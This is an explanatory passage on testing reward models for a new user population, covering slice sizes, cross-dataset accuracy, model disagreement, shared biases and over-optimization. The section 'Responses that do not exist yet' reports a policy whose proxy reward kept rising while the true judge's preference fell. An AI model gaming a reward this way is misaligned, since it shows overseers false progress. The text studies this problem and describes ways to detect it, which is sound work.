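A classifier can also distinguish datasets by differences that may not matter to the reward model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths for two public preference datasets. Prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. A classifier could tell the two apart by length alone, which wouldn't show whether length matters to the reward model. A classifier also can't detect differences that don't appear in the text. If the students who judged the company's comparisons wanted thorough answers and residents want short ones, the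 prompts and responses could match perfectly and the preferences would still be wrong for residents.

### Counting comparisons in each slice

A slice might be questions about medicines, or questions about medicines in Spanish. The number of comparisons in a slice limits how precisely the company can measure the reward model's accuracy on it. If the true accuracy is about 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly as follows:

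| Test comparisons in the slice | Margin of error, in points either way |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 400 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 |

With ten comparisons, the uncertainty is about 30 points either way, so the company can't tell a useless reward model from an excellent one. The figures also assume that the comparisons are independent. Ten judgments by one rater, or ten near-duplicates of the same question, contain less information than ten independent comparisons.

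The number of slices grows quickly. Five topics, four languages and three conversation lengths make 60 slices, and testing each with 100 comparisons would take 6,000 judgments. By chance alone, about three of the 60 estimates would miss the true accuracy by more than the margin of error, so the company should retest a slice that looks bad before spending much on it.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) shows how an average can hide differences in results. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts in clearly different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. They then rewrote each prompt four ways, so that each version called for one of the answers. Zhou and Li checked whether 24 reward models gave the fitting answer the highest score. These are the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best model at judging pairs.

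| Slice | Accuracy on pairs | Picks the right answer out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent on pairs and 25 percent when choosing among four responses. The model averages 70.0 and 49.2 percent, but it is noticeably worse at reasoning than these overall figures suggest. The last column matters more for training because a policy learns to produce whichever of many possible responses scores highest, and a scoring error on any one of them can spoil the result. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the items, so the benchmark measures whether reward models follow stated preferences about style, not whether they would predict real users' choices.

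### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Counting shows which slices of the domain have little data. To find out whether the reward model fails there, the company should ask people from the target population to judge the current policy's answers to new prompts from those slices. If the company reuses old comparisons, it will test the model on the same kind of data that the model learned from.

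Published studies usually skip this step and instead train a reward model on one existing dataset and test it on another, which is easier. Le and colleagues did this with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets to study whether a large model can learn from a smaller model's labels. They also trained large models on the datasets' own labels, which shows how much of the failure is not due to the small model. The table gives accuracies for Llama reward models, the first three of which were trained on HelpSteer3.

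| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, the small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model trained on the dataset in the column heading | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The second model does barely better than chance on Anthropic's data, but a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would see 75.7 percent accuracy and be fairly satisfied. Better labels help, but the large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels still scores 11.7 points lower on Anthropic's data than one trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Across all the datasets and both model families, this gap between training elsewhere and training on the target averaged 5.2 points. Using the small model's labels in the ordinary way added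 only 1.15 points.

A reward model can even improve on familiar data while getting worse elsewhere. Le and colleagues designed a training method that keeps a reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the large model trained this way beat its small teacher by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 but did 2.6 points worse on Anthropic's data. The method usually helped, and it raised the second model in the table from 54.4 to 61.2 percent on Anthropic's data, but most of the average gap remained.

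Poor coverage doesn't explain all of this gap. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, raters and instructions, and UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 instead of people. Some of the gap may come from differences in what raters prefer, which more prompts wouldn't fix. To tell which problem it has, the company would need its own raters to rejudge a few of the old comparisons.

Reward models for other media sometimes have similar trouble. *SoliReward* (2025) tested models that score AI-generated videos. On one task, its model scored 79.0 percent on familiar data, compared with 54.9 percent for a rival, but on shifted data they scored 60.3 and 60.5 percent. On the other task, which concerned physical realism and deformed objects, its model's accuracy was 78.5 percent on familiar data and 80.1 percent on shifted data. A developer could not have predicted from the scores on familiar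 data which task would have the problem.

### Where reward models disagree

Human judgments are expensive, so the company will want to collect them where errors are likely. It can look for such places by scoring the same responses with several reward models and checking where the scores differ. Models trained on similar data tend to give similar scores where the data were plentiful and different scores where they were sparse.

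Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this with ten public reward models and 1,000 prompts that had no human labels. For each two models A and B, they rescaled the scores *s* to a common range and looked for the pairs of responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ with the largest value of

$$\left|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\right|$$

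The value is high when A strongly prefers one response and B strongly prefers the other. The test set had 450 items, ten such cases for each of the 45 pairs of models. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better in each. The best reward model agreed with Claude 91.6 percent of the time and the worst 24.9 percent.

These accuracies cover only pairs of responses that two models rank differently. One model must be right and the other wrong, so the ten figures average almost exactly 50 percent. A model at 24.9 percent is usually wrong when it disagrees with one of the other nine, but it may still rank most ordinary pairs correctly.

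The resulting ranking differed a good deal from that of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark with fixed questions. It also differed from Zhou and Li's ranking, where the Skywork model that came seventh of ten here came first. A reward model's score depends on the questions, so either test could mislead a company that wanted to buy the best one. The choice of judge matters too, because reward models that rate responses as Claude does will score well whether or not people agree with those ratings.

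Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, measured how well disagreement among preference models predicts error. They trained five models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, then checked the models' average prediction on new comparisons against the verdict of a language model that stood in for human judges. The average prediction matched that verdict 92.0 percent of the time on the tenth of comparisons where the five models disagreed least, and 59.4 percent of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most.

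Disagreement does predict errors, but only moderately well. The overall error rate was 24.3 percent, and the tenth of items with the most disagreement contained only about one in six of the errors. A company that collected judgments only on those items would miss the rest.

The team also trained two language models to look for weak spots. One wrote a response that should be easy to judge, and the other wrote an alternative meant to make the five preference models disagree as much as possible. Training raised the share of the pair's comparisons with high disagreement from 10 to 33.7 percent, and the share that both had high disagreement and turned out to be errors from 4.4 to 9.6 percent.

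This looks less impressive to a company paying for human judgments. About 30 percent of the trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons were errors, compared with roughly 44 percent for the untrained pair, inferred from the figures. Generating text costs less than human judgment, so the company might find more errors per dollar by having ordinary models write many more comparisons and sending people only those with high disagreement. Formenti and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether retraining the preference models on the errors they find improves them.

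### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement among reward models can't reveal a mistake they all make. For example, if correct answers in the company's data usually include caveats, five reward models trained on those data may all prefer an answer with the wrong dose and a caveat to one with the right dose and no caveat. Even on the comparisons where Formenti and colleagues' five models agreed most, 8 percent of the predictions were wrong. Training each model on a separate part of the dataset, as that team did, doesn't help if every part has the same bias. Adding reward models from other companies helps somewhat, though many of them were trained on the same few public datasets.

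The company should therefore spend part of its budget on comparisons chosen at random from real use. If it can afford 1,000 judgments, it might choose 300 at random, enough to estimate the reward model's overall accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. The other 700 can't be used for that estimate, because they were selected for high disagreement and would make the model look worse than it is. A random sample also guards against a collector who chooses prompts to favour one model.

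Fresh judgments won't expose a bias that the new raters share, so the company still needs pharmacists to check the doses.

### Responses that do not exist yet

All these tests use responses that some model has already written. Training then shifts the policy towards whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. The company can't calculate the coverage ratio for those answers in advance because it doesn't know what they will be.

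Sun and colleagues show how much this can hurt performance. They compared training on the true judge's scores with training on a reward model fitted to the judge's preferences on 120,000 prompts. Prompt coverage was good because those prompts came from the same site as the test prompts. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on new prompts from the site.

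| Size of the trained model | Trained on the judge's own scores | Trained on the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 78.6% | 57.3% |
| 70 billion parameters | 85.7% | 52.9% |

As training went on, the fitted model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. To a company that watched only the fitted model's scores, training would have seemed to be improving steadily. The judge in this experiment was a reward model, which is probably easier to imitate than a group of people, so the gap could be wider with human raters.

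The remedy is to collect comparisons in rounds. The company trains the policy, has it answer prompts from the target domain, asks people to judge those answers, refits the reward model and repeats. It should stop and go back to an earlier version if people begin to prefer the older answers while the reward model's scores are still rising. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on a second set of prompts rose from 85.5 percent after one round of training to 93.8 percent after three. But the true judge scored every answer in those rounds, which is more feedback than any company could buy from people.

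The company can also repair its prompt coverage in each round. Another 5,000 comparisons about medicines would raise that topic to 10 percent of the data and lower its ratio from 20 to 2. Or the company could count each of the existing 500 about 25 times, which would bring the ratio to 1 without any new judgments. Like reweighting raters, this magnifies every mistake in those 500 comparisons, and it can't add the question about blood thinners that nobody asked.
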